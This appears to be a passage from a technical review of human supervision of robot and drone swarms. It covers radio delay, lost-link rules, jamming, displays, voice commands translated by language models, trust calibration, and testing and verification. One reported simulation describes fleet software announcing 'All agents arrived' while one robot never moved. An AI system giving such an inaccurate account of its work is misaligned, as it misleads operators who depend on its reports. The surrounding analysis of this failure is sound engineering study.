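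The shadows moved in straight lines, although the robots kept turning towards their neighbours' headings. Walker later suggested that a prediction could take these interactions into account, or show the expected centre and outline of the group instead of 40 separate shadows. Either change would matter more as the delay grows. A signal to Mars takes between 3 and 22 minutes, so an operator on Earth would wait 6 to 44 minutes to see the result of an order. A straight-line forecast would be worthless over that period, and the operator could do little more than set goals.

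#### Did waiting help?

The last two rows of the table show that, surprisingly, the swarm was better connected with the delay than without it. The connectivity measure is zero when the swarm has split into separate groups and rises as the robots have more links with one another. Participants who had to wait for results gave about a third fewer commands, so the robots had longer to settle after each one. Walker and colleagues take this as evidence of neglect benevolence.

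The experiment is only partial evidence, because the definition requires that waiting improve performance, and in the delayed missions people waited longer but found fewer targets. Delay also gives operators an out-of-date picture of the swarm, and the experiment cannot separate the harm this does from any benefit of waiting. A cleaner test would make some operators wait while showing them a live display. In their survey, Kolling and colleagues say research on this task showed that operators who gave frequent commands performed worse. Walker and colleagues' figures show a loss of cohesion more clearly than a drop in targets found.

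Participants who often applied the constraints after a heading command covered more ground with at least six robots than those who seldom did, but the swarm's direction was further from the one they wanted. Both groups found similar numbers of targets. The best waiting time in this task therefore depended on whether the operator needed accurate direction or more coverage.

In the delayed missions, participants gave fewer headings, but they usually ordered the robots into formation before they could have seen whether the turn had worked. They issued only 27% to 30% of their constraint commands more than 20 seconds after the heading.

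### Old reports and broken groups

A swarm is especially prone to delay because its robots share a limited link. Walker gives the example of 200 robots on a flat plane, each reporting two coordinates, a heading and a speed. At 16 bits per value, one update of the whole swarm takes 200 × 4 × 16 = 12,800 bits. A good radio link, even one to the Moon, can carry that easily, but such links are not available everywhere. At 1,000 bits per second, one update would take almost 13 seconds, and doubling the number of robots would double that time.

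The reports also have different ages. If 100 drones take turns reporting, one every tenth of a second, the newest dot on the map is current and the oldest is ten seconds old. At 15 metres per second, the oldest dot can be 150 metres from the drone it represents. The operator may see an arrangement that never existed, and a straight line of drones can appear bent or broken. Engineers call this asynchrony. Kolling and colleagues list asynchrony, latency and bandwidth as the main practical problems for a swarm operator.

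Showing the age of each dot would at least let the operator see which ones to doubt. A summary calculated by the swarm, like the one that worked well in Nunnally and colleagues' experiment, needs far less bandwidth. But the robots must exchange data to produce it, and any that have drifted out of range are missing from the summary.

An operator's orders can themselves split a swarm. In the simulation by Walker and colleagues, robots detected neighbours up to 4 metres away. Each new heading brought a new set of individual errors, so the robots set off in different directions until averaging corrected them. Two robots 3 metres apart that moved directly away from each other would separate at 1 metre per second and lose contact after one second, before the next round of averaging. The risk is lower once the swarm has had time to agree on a direction, so an operator who keeps changing the heading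 keeps returning the robots to the stage when they are most likely to separate.

Kolling and colleagues note that the mathematical guarantees for many swarm behaviours depend on which robots can communicate with each other. The operator's orders move the robots and so change these links, which means an order can affect the guarantees it relies on. The same order can therefore be safe for a compact swarm but split one that is stretched out.

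When links are patchy, an order may reach only part of the swarm. Suppose the operator broadcasts to 100 drones and each has a 95% chance of receiving the message. On average, five miss it. If the losses are independent, the chance that all 100 receive it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and sending it three times raises that chance to almost 99%. But losses are seldom independent, because a drone behind a hill will probably miss all three messages. Drones can relay messages around the hill, but this adds delay and cannot reach a group that has lost contact with the rest.

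When an order reaches only some of the drones, the swarm can move in a way that nobody ordered. Suppose a swarm is flying east and half the drones receive an order to turn north. If all the drones keep averaging their headings equally, the whole swarm may end up flying north-east.

Repeating an order is safe only if a second copy changes nothing, as with "fly to the school" or "stop". Repeating "turn left by 30 degrees" is unsafe because a drone that receives it three times turns by 90 degrees, while one that receives it once turns by 30. Delay causes a similar problem when an old order arrives after a newer one. If each order carries a sequence number, the robots can ignore any that is older than the last one they obeyed.

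### Stopping or recalling a swarm

An operator who wants to end a mission faces all these difficulties at once. The order has to reach every robot, including those that have become separated from the swarm, and the operator has to find out whether it did. A drone that does not confirm a recall may have missed the order, or it may already be flying home with a broken transmitter.

A single stop order to a mixed swarm also needs a separate meaning for each type of machine. The wheeled robots in the experiment by Walker and colleagues stopped their motors and stood still. A rotor drone that stopped its motors would fall, and a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay in the air.

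Robots that are out of contact can't receive orders, so what they do depends on a rule stored on board. Someone has to choose that rule before launch, along with the other limits on the mission. The main options for this rule all have drawbacks.

| When the link fails, the robot | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Continues with its last order | Short gaps in contact during a planned search | The operator cannot correct or end a mission that has become wrong |
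| Holds its position | A brief fault in the radio network | It stays out of contact until its battery runs low |
| Goes back to where it last had contact | Hills and buildings that block the signal | It shuttles back and forth at the edge of radio range |
| Returns to base | Long or permanent loss | Many robots converge at once, perhaps without coordinating |
| Lands or shuts down | Cases where a moving robot is the greatest danger | It comes down in water, on a road or on people |

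A robot also needs a way to detect that the link has failed. In one method, the operator's station sends a regular signal, and the robot applies its rule if none arrives for a set time. Unlike a stop order, this method requires continuing permission for the robot to go on, so a broken radio ends the mission. With a limit of ten seconds, a drone flying at 15 metres per second travels 150 metres before it reacts. A limit of one second cuts this to 15 metres, but then every short gap in reception can send drones home.

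In a swarm, one robot's response to a lost link can affect the others. Suppose a chain of drones relays messages from the base to a team at a school, and one drone near the base loses its link and flies home. Every drone beyond it now loses contact and follows its own rule for lost contact. If the rule is to return to base, the whole chain comes back because of one faulty radio. If it is to hold position, the team stays at the school until someone sends a replacement relay. If the drones nearby align their headings with their neighbours', the first one to leave may also draw away others whose links still work.

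Designers can reduce these effects by having a robot announce that it is leaving, so that its neighbours stop copying it and another robot takes over as relay. They can also have robots follow several rules in sequence, such as holding position for 30 seconds, then going back to the last point of contact, then returning to base. Testing each rule on one drone may not show what happens when fifty drones apply it together.

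The operator also has to know the rule for what a drone does when it loses contact. A drone that turns round because it has lost contact looks the same on the map as one obeying a recall, and its last displayed position may not show that it has turned. In OFFSET, a display without positions also delayed the order to return. If the operator has to select robots on the display to recall them, recall will fail when the display does. The operator should therefore be able to send a recall order to all robots without knowing where they are.

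An operator who works among the robots depends less on a remote link. In one system in the survey by Kolling and colleagues, the operator wears an orange glove, and the robots that can see it compare what they detect and reach a consensus on what the gesture means. Gestures require a line of sight, so even an operator in the middle of a large swarm cannot reach robots around a corner.

### Why jamming encourages autonomy

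In war, an opponent may jam the link, which makes it harder to decide what a swarm should do when it loses contact. If the swarm stops, anyone with a strong enough jammer can stop it. If it carries on, jamming is less effective, but the swarm's own operator can no longer stop it either. No rule avoids this trade-off, because a robot that receives nothing has no information about whether its operator would have wanted it to stop.

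Armed forces that expect jamming have a reason to move decisions from the operator to the robots, because an opponent gains less by cutting off a swarm that depends less on outside signals. But the operator then loses influence when their information is most out of date and the situation may have changed most since the last order.

Robots can avoid collisions, keep formation and find their way home without a link, and these abilities make a recall more reliable. Letting them continue with actions that needed a person's approval while the link worked is a separate choice. A designer could make each approval expire after a few minutes, so that a drone that has lost contact keeps flying safely but does nothing that requires new approval. Jamming would then stop the mission, but the swarm would not continue to act on old approvals. A force that must complete the mission will be tempted to lengthen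 the expiry time or remove it.

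## Displays, spoken commands and the operator's trust

An operator who cannot see the swarm directly knows only what the display shows, and sends every order through the same equipment. Its designers have to choose what to show, how much of each order to leave to software, and how to warn the operator when the software may be wrong.

### What the display shows

A display can show each robot, a summary of the group, or progress towards the goal. For the drones over the flooded valley, these would be a map with a hundred dots, an outline of the group with its average heading, and a map shaded where they have searched.

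| The display shows | The operator can detect | The operator can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each robot | A drone that has stopped, fallen behind or left the group | A slow change in the whole group, or a search that will not finish in time |
| A summary of the group | Drift, spreading, or disagreement about the heading | One faulty drone, or a split that leaves the averages unchanged |
| Progress towards the goal | Ground that no drone has searched | The reason for a gap, or a faulty sensor |

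The map of searched ground comes closest to showing what the operator wants to know, but its accuracy depends on the rule for shading it. If the software shades every field that a drone has flown over, it will mark a field as searched even if the drone had mud on its lens. Only the drone's camera picture would reveal the fault, so the operator needs to be able to trace a patch of the map to the drones that searched it.

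In *ecological interface design*, designers first identify the goals, resources and physical constraints of a job, then draw them on the screen so that the operator can see what is still possible. *An Ecological Approach to the Supervisory Control of UAV Swarms*, a study from Delft University of Technology, applied this method to a surveillance mission with four aircraft. The display showed how much ground the aircraft would cover and how far they could still fly.

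Suppose an aircraft has enough battery for 20 minutes at 15 metres per second, or 18 kilometres, and its remaining search lines add up to 22 kilometres. On an ordinary map its dot looks normal until the battery runs low. If the display shows range and coverage together, the operator can see at once that the aircraft will leave 4 kilometres unsearched, and can assign them to another aircraft.

In the Delft evaluation, ten participants controlled the four aircraft and dealt with problems during the mission. They also understood the system better and found creative solutions where fixed procedures failed. But the sample was so small that even if all ten succeeded, the true failure rate could still be one in four. An operator can also attend to four aircraft one by one, so it is uncertain whether the design would help with a hundred.

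More detailed images do not always improve an operator's results. In *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2023), Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues asked 120 participants to find casualties with a simulated swarm in a limited time. One group could request high-quality pictures, while the other had to decide from low-quality ones. The first group reported a higher workload and more trust in the swarm, but the number of casualties identified correctly did not differ significantly between the groups. Abioye and colleagues conclude that data quality had no impact on success, which is a slightly stronger claim than the lack of a significant difference supports. The extra trust is a warning sign because it came without measurably better results.

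### Measuring what the operator knows

*Situation awareness* means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Researchers often infer it from performance, which is risky because an operator can fail despite being well informed or succeed by luck. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) measured awareness and performance separately in an experiment at UNSW Canberra. *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025), by the same researchers, describes the interface and the results of the task.

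The researchers drew up ten design principles from earlier work. Several concern the operator's mental effort. An interface should reduce what people have to remember, help them direct their attention, and make it easy to switch between human control and the swarm's own behaviour. The resulting tablet display showed working robots in dark blue, trapped ones in yellow and disabled ones in light blue. The designers did not let operators select single robots, because tapping one in a dense group is difficult.

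The 31 participants each completed six five-minute tasks, in which 20 simulated robots searched for a target. Participants received warnings of hazards that would disable any robot entering them. These hazards appeared at scattered points, moved across the map or spread from one square to its neighbours. Participants tapped squares on the map to make the robots avoid them, and swiped to push nearby robots in one direction.

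At least one robot ended within 12 metres of the target in 98% of the 186 tasks. Half of the robots still working did so in 85% of tasks, three quarters in 63% and all of them in 19%. (The paper's abstract gives 67% for half of the robots, but the results give that figure for the group's centre.) The 98% is weak evidence for the interface, because the robots could find the target by themselves and the researchers did not test them without an operator or with a different display.

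Moving hazards disabled the most robots, with a median of 7 out of 20, compared with 3.5 for scattered hazards. This is probably because a marked square stays marked after the hazard moves, so the operator has to keep removing old marks and adding new ones. Misplaced beacons cause similar problems.

To measure awareness, the software paused each task twice, hid the screen and presented 14 questions each time, such as where the robots were or how many might soon be disabled. In the second round of tasks, participants with higher scores tended to finish with the group's centre closer to the target (a correlation of −0.61). The correlation was stronger for perceiving (−0.64) and anticipating (−0.60) than for understanding (−0.32). Wattearachchi and colleagues conclude that displays should support perceiving and anticipating. But having the group near the target may also have raised the scores,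 since the robots are easier to locate when most of them have gathered there.

Participants also rated their own awareness, but these ratings were not significantly linked to performance. Designers who only ask people whether they felt well informed may therefore choose the wrong display. It is unclear how the self-ratings relate to measured awareness. The reported correlation of −0.51 would mean that people who knew more felt less informed, but the text describes the two as rising together.

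Wattearachchi and colleagues call the interface learnable, but practice had mixed effects. With scattered hazards, the median distance from the group's centre to the target fell from 7.8 metres in the first round to 2.5 in the second. With moving hazards, it rose from 2.4 to 9.5 metres. Overall measured awareness did not change significantly for any hazard.

### From students to trained crews

Most of the 31 participants were students with no expertise in operating robots. They watched a ten-minute video before starting, and the simulation had no radio delay, sensor noise or mechanical faults. Trained crews would know their equipment much better, but they might be tired, frightened or responsible for someone's life.

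Some findings should still carry over. If a display leaves out the information needed to notice that the swarm has split, an experienced crew may suspect a split but cannot see it. Success rates and workload scores carry over much less well, because training and stress change them in opposite directions by unknown amounts.

Sound feedback leaves the operator's eyes free, and *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that it speeds up reactions when a vehicle deviates from its plan. The paper also cites a 2022 experiment by Dunn and colleagues, in which sound feedback improved remote vehicle operators' decisions when their workload was low, but added stress and worsened their spatial orientation when it was high. Tests on relaxed volunteers alone would have missed this harm. Designers therefore need to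 test emergency displays with the intended crews under a realistic workload, including the interruptions that strained the commanders at OFFSET.

### From a spoken order to a plan

An operator using menus has to translate an intention into commands the software accepts. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) describes this as a substantial mental burden. Interfaces built since 2025 use a language model for much of this translation. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that can turn ordinary sentences into structured instructions.

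The system by Ameri and colleagues shows how this works. Suppose the operator says, "Drone two, go to the school and inspect the roof."

1. Speech-recognition software turns the sound into text, perhaps with a mistake such as "drone too".
2. A small language model corrects likely mishearings and splits the sentence into two orders, "go to" and "inspect". For each, it fills in the action, the drone or team, any details such as the place, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It has to choose from 13 actions and nine names of drones and teams, or answer "unknown". If it had to correct a word, it lowers the confidence by at least 0.1.
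3. Conventional software rejects actions that are impossible at that moment, such as landing a drone that is already on the ground.
4. If the confidence is high enough, the order goes ahead. If it is lower, the system asks the operator to confirm or repeat it. Critical orders, such as aborting a mission, always need confirmation.
5. A separate planner assigns the work and controls the drones.

The language model never flies a drone, so it can only err by misinterpreting the order. But the same model also produces the confidence score, so a misinterpretation with a high score can pass the fourth step.

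Majeed and Majid (2026), in *CommandSwarm*, let the language model do more of the planning. Their system translates speech or text from several languages into English, and a safety filter can reject the command. The language model then writes a behaviour tree, a branching plan built from a fixed list of actions and conditions, such as "move until you detect the target, then turn red". Another program checks the tree's structure and rejects any action not on the list, and a simulator runs the trees that pass. The faster of the two speech translators they tested took about four seconds per command, which adds to the delays on the radio link.

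Other systems let the operator give orders in several ways. With *SwarmChat*, developed by Eumi, Abbass and Marcus (2025), the operator can type, speak or steer the robots directly, using fixed commands or free sentences. A preliminary evaluation found high user satisfaction, but satisfaction does not measure how reliably the interface sends the right robot.

### How often the software gets an order wrong

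Ameri and colleagues ran 10,000 test commands through their system, first with clear sound and then with added noise. They also tested it without the instructions for correcting misheard words.

| Share of commands | Clear, no correction | Clear, with correction | Noisy, no correction | Noisy, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action | 84.8% | 91.5% | 76.0% | 84.6% |
| Correct drone or team | 57.4% | 75.4% | 51.3% | 70.4% |
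| Both correct | 50.6% | 70.5% | 42.5% | 62.9% |
| Critical commands carried out in error | 32.0% | 7.4% | 41.4% | 15.3% |

Correction helped a lot, but even with clear sound the system got the action, the recipient or both wrong in about three commands out of ten. Sending the order to the wrong drone was the more common mistake, because numbers and colours sound like other words. For example, the system transcribed "two" as "too" and "red" as "read", and in one case it turned "Drone four, zoom" into "Drone person". It recognised the long, distinctive word "altitude" almost perfectly, so designers could prevent some errors by choosing names and commands that do not sound alike.

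The researchers had hoped to bring the rate of wrongly executed critical commands close to zero. An operator asked to confirm a wrong landing order might have stopped it, but no human operators took part. The voices were synthetic, based on 14 speakers with 11 regional accents, and some of the speech was hard even for people to understand. The researchers also left out the drone's name in 15% of commands and turned 5% of harmless commands into critical ones. Real crews might speak more clearly than the test voices, but they might also shout, interrupt themselves or use phrases missing from the tests.

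Clearly spoken commands can still be ambiguous. In this system, "suspend" makes a drone hover, while "abort" ends the mission and makes it return or land. An operator who says "Stop what you are doing" could mean either, and the language model sometimes selected the wrong one, which could put a drone in the water if it were flying over a flooded valley.

Fixed command words would prevent this mistake. *JSwarm* (2022) goes further and proposes a small language for directing swarms, modelled on Jingulu, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia with only three main verbs: "do", "go" and "come". These verbs suit robots whose rules consist largely of attraction and repulsion. Operators would have to learn the language, but its sentences would be less ambiguous.

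Error rates also depend on what researchers count as success. Majeed and Majid measured how often a language model wrote a plan that passed the structural check, though a plan can pass and still send the robots to do the wrong thing. After additional training on 2,063 artificial examples, one model passed in 72% of 50 test cases. With two sample plans in its instructions, it passed in 98%.

*Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025) describes an earlier test that measured whether a single drone completed its mission. The best combination of a language model and an image-recognition model succeeded in 40% of missions. The figures from these tests are not comparable, because the models and tasks differed. One successful demonstration is also weak evidence that any such system is reliable, because identical inputs can lead to different swarm behaviour, as *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026)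 notes.

### Valid plans for the wrong task

Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, traced what happened to orders after a language model turned them into plans. They separated four questions: whether a plan has the right structure, whether it matches what the operator meant, whether the robots can physically carry it out, and whether they have done so. A plan can pass one of these checks and fail any of the others.

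In 44 test cases without robots, between 70.0% and 87.3% of the plans passed, depending on the model and its settings. The checks covered each plan's structure and some of the order's requirements. One case, for example, checked that the plan named the right robots and gave them different destinations, but not that they were the destinations the operator had asked for. The share of correct plans may therefore be lower.

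The researchers also ran the system with 20 simulated robots. In one session, the operator asked for a column, with three robots following a leader. The first plan placed the followers 1.5, 3 and 4.5 metres behind the leader. When the operator later repeated the request, the second plan placed all three beside the leader, in a row 4.5 metres wide. This plan also had a valid structure, so the software accepted it and the robots formed a row. The route planner then found no path for the formation's next move. In a corridor wide enough for the row, nothing would have stopped the robots from continuing in the wrong shape.

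In another run, the system reported "All agents arrived" while one of the robots in the operator's order was still at its starting point. The software had made a new plan without that robot and checked only whether the others had arrived. A person reading the message would have had no reason to look for the missing robot.

All 18 mission runs selected by Tuzov and colleagues completed their tasks, but this is not a success rate. Two of the runs replaced earlier ones that had stalled at four of five tasks, and were carried out after the researchers had changed the software. The researchers acknowledge this and instead use the runs to show where errors arise. They recommend checking the final assignments, destinations and results against the original command.

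The operator can do part of this check before the robots move, if the display shows the plan on a map. The operator can then see whether the robots will form a row or a column, whereas a spoken "Forming column" would sound right in either case. But every check takes time, which spoken orders were meant to save. Ameri and colleagues warn that a system with almost no dangerous errors becomes unusable if it constantly interrupts the operator.

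Spoken commands suit orders that the operator can easily check on the map and reverse, such as sending a drone to look at a roof. A dedicated button is safer for stopping or recalling the swarm because the software doesn't have to interpret what the operator said.

### The Pentagon's voice contest

In January 2026 the US military began a $100 million contest for software that turns a commander's intent into instructions for groups of unmanned vehicles. The software was to accept voice, text and touch, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose group helped to launch the contest, told vendors that troops should command in plain language, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors" (Defense One, 2026). The military wanted any service member to be able to command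 the vehicles this way without the special training that remote pilots need, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026).

Two of the teams selected for the Pentagon's drone swarm contest planned to use an OpenAI language model. Unnamed people familiar with the plans said the model would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm or choose targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026). DroneDJ (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that people familiar with the contest considered it critical to limit such models to translation. Google was among the successful bidders but withdrew in February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Drops Out of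 Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

Limiting a language model to translation prevents it from choosing the mission, but the errors that Ameri and colleagues and Tuzov and colleagues found were errors of translation. A model that turns "stop" into "land", or a column into a row, has changed the order before any other software receives it. The accounts of the contest describe aims and bids but give no error rates, so there is no public basis for judging whether the military systems do better than the academic ones. The accounts also don't show how untrained users would notice a mistranslation. Plain-language commands spare the operator from learning menus, but the operator still has to know what the swarm can do and how to tell when it is not doing what was ordered.

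### Trusting the swarm the right amount

*Calibrated trust* means relying on a machine as much as its reliability in the current conditions justifies. *Overtrust* means relying on it more than that. *Automation bias* is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than other evidence. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because no alarm sounded.

Calibrated trust has to vary with the conditions. Suppose the drones mark 100 shapes as possible survivors, 60 on open ground and 40 under trees. On open ground 95% of the marks are correct, but under trees only half are. Checking the picture for each mark takes 15 seconds. An operator can find 20 false marks in ten minutes by checking those under trees, but only three in 15 minutes by checking those on open ground. An operator who knows only that 77% of all marks are correct cannot tell where checking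 is worthwhile.

Too little trust also does harm, because it can lead the operator to intervene while the robots are still settling.

People find it hard to judge how much to trust a swarm because they see its movements immediately but its results only later, if at all. Nam, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms with Varied Levels of Autonomy*, found that trust depended more on the swarm's visible form than on its performance. An operator may therefore distrust a scattered swarm that is covering the ground well, or fail to notice that a compact, orderly one is searching the wrong area.

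Miyauchi, Groß and Chen (2026), in *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, found something similar when they asked which swarms people would like to work with. Psychologists use "warmth" for how friendly and helpful others seem, and "competence" for how capable they seem. The researchers created 125 versions of a swarm of ten simulated robots. The versions differed in the robots' speed, the distance they kept from one another, and how long a robot that had found the target spent telling its neighbours about it before going there. Ninety people watched 15 versions each and rated every swarm's warmth, competence and appeal as a teammate.

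People rated robots as warmer when the robots shared information for longer, and as more competent when they kept further apart. The effects were modest. Increasing sharing from none to 16 seconds raised the predicted warmth rating by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. Speed had no measurable effect on either rating, although it changed how quickly the robots completed the task.

Average completion times ranged from 13 to 103 seconds across versions but had little influence on which swarms people preferred. On a common scale, performance had a statistical weight of 0.12, compared with 0.74 for warmth and 0.92 for competence. Part of this gap probably comes from the method, since each person rated warmth, competence and preference in one sitting, while a clock measured performance. Preferring a swarm as a teammate is also different from relying on it when something goes wrong.

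In a second experiment, 16 people each steered one robot in the swarm. The differences between the groups of swarms broadly persisted, but these participants rated the warmest and most competent swarms lower than the observers had, and the coldest and least competent ones higher. Miyauchi and colleagues attribute the shift to taking part rather than watching, but the way they selected the swarms offers a simpler explanation. They had picked swarms with extreme ratings in the first experiment, and extreme ratings tend to move back towards the average when other people rate the same swarms.

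A computer model illustrates how people could trust a robot highly even when it performs poorly. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) simulated people working with an unreliable robot that succeeded in only 33% of its tasks. Their average trust still rose to 73, the highest in any scenario, compared with 61 in a scenario with a heavy workload and stable reliability. The result depends on the rules programmed into the simulated people, so it shows how overtrust could persist but not how often real operators overtrust robots.

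*Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, 2026) argues that operators need an accurate idea of how the system works, and that the system should give its reasons and its confidence for each decision. Stating confidence can help only if the figure is accurate. If software reports 90% confidence for interpretations that are correct 70% of the time, operators who believe the figure will trust the software too much. In a decentralised swarm, a short explanation can also make many local reactions look like a single decision, which is the misreading it was meant to prevent.

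Automation bias can also weaken the confirmation step in voice control. After fifty correct interpretations, an operator may confirm the fifty-first without reading it. Before anyone depends on the system, designers can measure this by planting errors in training missions, such as a row where the operator asked for a column, and counting how many the crew catches when rested and when overloaded.

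## Testing and limiting a swarm before launch

Planting errors in training missions shows whether a crew notices a fault, but it does not remove faults from the swarm's software or limit the damage if the crew notices too late. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by an American advocacy group, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight of a weapon are largely fixed by the time armed forces put it into service. Much therefore depends on what engineers test and what commanders rule out before launch.

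### Why checking each robot is not enough

An engineer can show that a single robot meets its specification, but the swarm's behavior also depends on how the robots' states combine. Each extra robot multiplies the number of combinations. If each robot has five possible states, such as searching, carrying, avoiding an obstacle, returning and charging, 10 robots have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, joint states, and 20 robots have 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. A computer that checked a million joint states per second would take about ten seconds for 10 robots and three years for 20. Engineers call this growth the state-space explosion, and the example leaves out positions, speeds and battery levels.

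Robots that each work correctly alone can still fail as a group. If two robots meet in a doorway and both follow the rule "wait until the way is clear", they wait forever. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, found a milder version of this problem in a simulation of five robots that fetch items in a public cloakroom. The robots were more often avoiding obstacles than doing their work, which they feared could lead to livelock, where robots keep moving but make no progress. Because groups can fail in such ways, *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) suggests that a team may need its own verification even when engineers have verified every member.

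Randomness makes swarms even harder to test. Verbruggen explains that programmers deliberately add some so that the robots do not all take the same action at once. As a result, two runs from the same starting positions can differ, with one harmless and the other dangerous. Timing differences have a similar effect. If ten robots each act once and the order matters, they can act in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders, so an engineer who sees a fault may be unable to reproduce it.

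When a swarm meets another swarm, testers also have to consider the other swarm's states. Two swarms of ten robots together have the same 95 trillion joint states as one swarm of twenty, and the testers may know nothing about the other swarm's program.

Identical robots can also share a fault. In 2007 eight American F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line together and all their onboard computers crashed, according to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018). The pilots lost navigation and had to follow their tanker aircraft back to land. A swarm can usually keep working when a few robots break down separately, but not when a software fault disables all of them at once.

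### Simulation and field trials

Simulations are easy to repeat, but a successful run shows only that the swarm worked in that run, and only if the simulator represents the robots and their surroundings correctly. Field trials remove most of the doubt about the simulator's accuracy, but they cost far more, so engineers can run only a few.

Abeywickrama and colleagues tested whether the cloakroom robots would stay out of a zone in front of a fire exit and enter a buffer around it no more than one at a time. They ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator that assumed perfect object recognition, 10 in a detailed simulator that included friction and sensor noise, and 5 with real robots. Each trial lasted 200 seconds.

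The robots broke the fire-exit rule at every level of testing. On average, a robot was in the forbidden zone for 46 seconds in the detailed simulation and 73 seconds in the real trials. More than one robot was in the buffer for 11 seconds in the simulation and 44 in the real trials. There were only five real trials, so these gaps could come from chance as well as from errors in the simulator. The cameras tracking the real robots also lost track of them at times, once for almost 23 seconds.

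The agreement between the methods offers limited reassurance, because any reasonable test would have caught these robots breaking the rule. They wandered at random and had no means of recognising the fire exit. The experiment did not address the harder question of whether simulation and reality would also agree about a rare fault.

There is little field evidence of any kind for flying swarms. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveyed 330 research papers that proposed new methods for swarms. Only 8% included outdoor experiments, and 1% tested more than three drones outdoors.

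### How many successful runs are enough?

If a swarm completes n independent test runs without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, it takes about 300 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below one in 10,000.

Even a very low failure rate may be too high for a weapon. During the first phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in a region with more than sixty batteries of Patriot, the US Army's surface-to-air missile system. *Army of None* puts the number of possible encounters between batteries and aircraft in the millions. At one failure per million, a few million encounters would produce several failures. Testers would need about three million flawless trials to show a rate that low. Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft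 during the invasion, and two of those incidents had different causes.

The bound also assumes that test conditions match those of real use, but an opponent has reason to look for conditions that the testers left out. The US defence department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons therefore requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. Scharre (2023) notes that these measures must now provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, whereas the earlier directive said "ensure", and he calls the new wording softer. The new wording is also more realistic, because no finite number of trials can ensure anything, but it does not specify how much confidence is sufficient. It may change again, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

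### Proofs about a model

Formal verification uses mathematics to check every case. In model checking, software explores all the states of a simplified model of the swarm. It either confirms that a property always holds or produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to a violation. Probabilistic versions calculate how likely a violation is. These results apply to the real robots only as far as the model matches them.

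The state-space explosion forces engineers to simplify their models. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) cites experiments in which checking a model close to the robots' actual program was feasible only with fewer than four robots. Abeywickrama and colleagues instead treated the robots as interchangeable and counted how many were in each state. In the example with five states, this reduces the joint states of 20 robots from 95 trillion to 10,626. However, a count cannot show whether two searching robots are about to collide.

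They also used averages from the simulations in their model, so the simulators' errors carry over into their proofs. Averaging 1,000 runs may hide the rare one that a safety check should catch. Some faults are better tested physically. *AERoS* (2023), a procedure for assuring the safety of swarms, recommends physical or simulated tests for a faulty motor, whose physics is hard to model, and formal checks for questions such as how long robots remain stationary.

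#### Controllers built from a specification

Engineers can also write down the rules first and let software build a controller that obeys them. One method is *supervisory control theory*, which is easy to confuse with supervisory control by a person. In the theory, the "supervisor" is software, and no human needs to be involved.

Designers describe what a robot can do as separate events, such as "start moving" or "receive a request", and state which sequences of events are allowed. An algorithm uses both descriptions to produce a supervisor that blocks any controllable event that would lead to a violation. For instance, the supervisor can stop a robot from leaving its place in a chain of radio relays, but it can't block uncontrollable events such as the radio signal fading.

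*Multi-Operator Control of Connectivity-Preserving Robot Swarms* (Miyauchi, 2024) states that the resulting controller will follow the specification and be non-blocking, meaning that it can finish its task from any point it reaches. This guarantee assumes that the list of events describes the robots adequately and their sensors report the events correctly. Software can also generate the robots' code directly from the models, which avoids programming mistakes.

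Miyauchi used the method for robots that keep several operators connected while they explore an area. The evidence that the robots form short, efficient networks comes from experiments, not from the proof. Miyauchi tested the method in simulations with up to 6 operators and 144 robots, and on physical robots.

Any proof also depends on writing the right rule. The cloakroom rule required that fewer than 10% of the robots stand still outside the delivery area for more than ten seconds. This allows nine robots to stop in a swarm of 100, but none in the swarm of five that the researchers tested, because one robot is 20% of that swarm.

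### Monitors that override a robot

A run-time monitor checks the robot during the mission and takes over when a violation is close, rather than predicting every situation before launch. Phillips and colleagues tested such a monitor outdoors on a swarm of eight drones.

Every half second, each drone calculated a box meant to contain every position and speed it could have during the next four seconds, allowing for errors in satellite positioning. It radioed this box to the others. If a drone received a box that overlapped its own, it braked and hovered until the ground station gave the all-clear. The researchers ordered all the drones to the same point at the same height to provoke collisions.

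The monitor detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before they would have happened. By the rule for flawless runs, the failure rate could still be about 2%, assuming the 140 attempts were independent. The paper also gives 140 as the total number of individual drone flights, so there may have been fewer separate tests.

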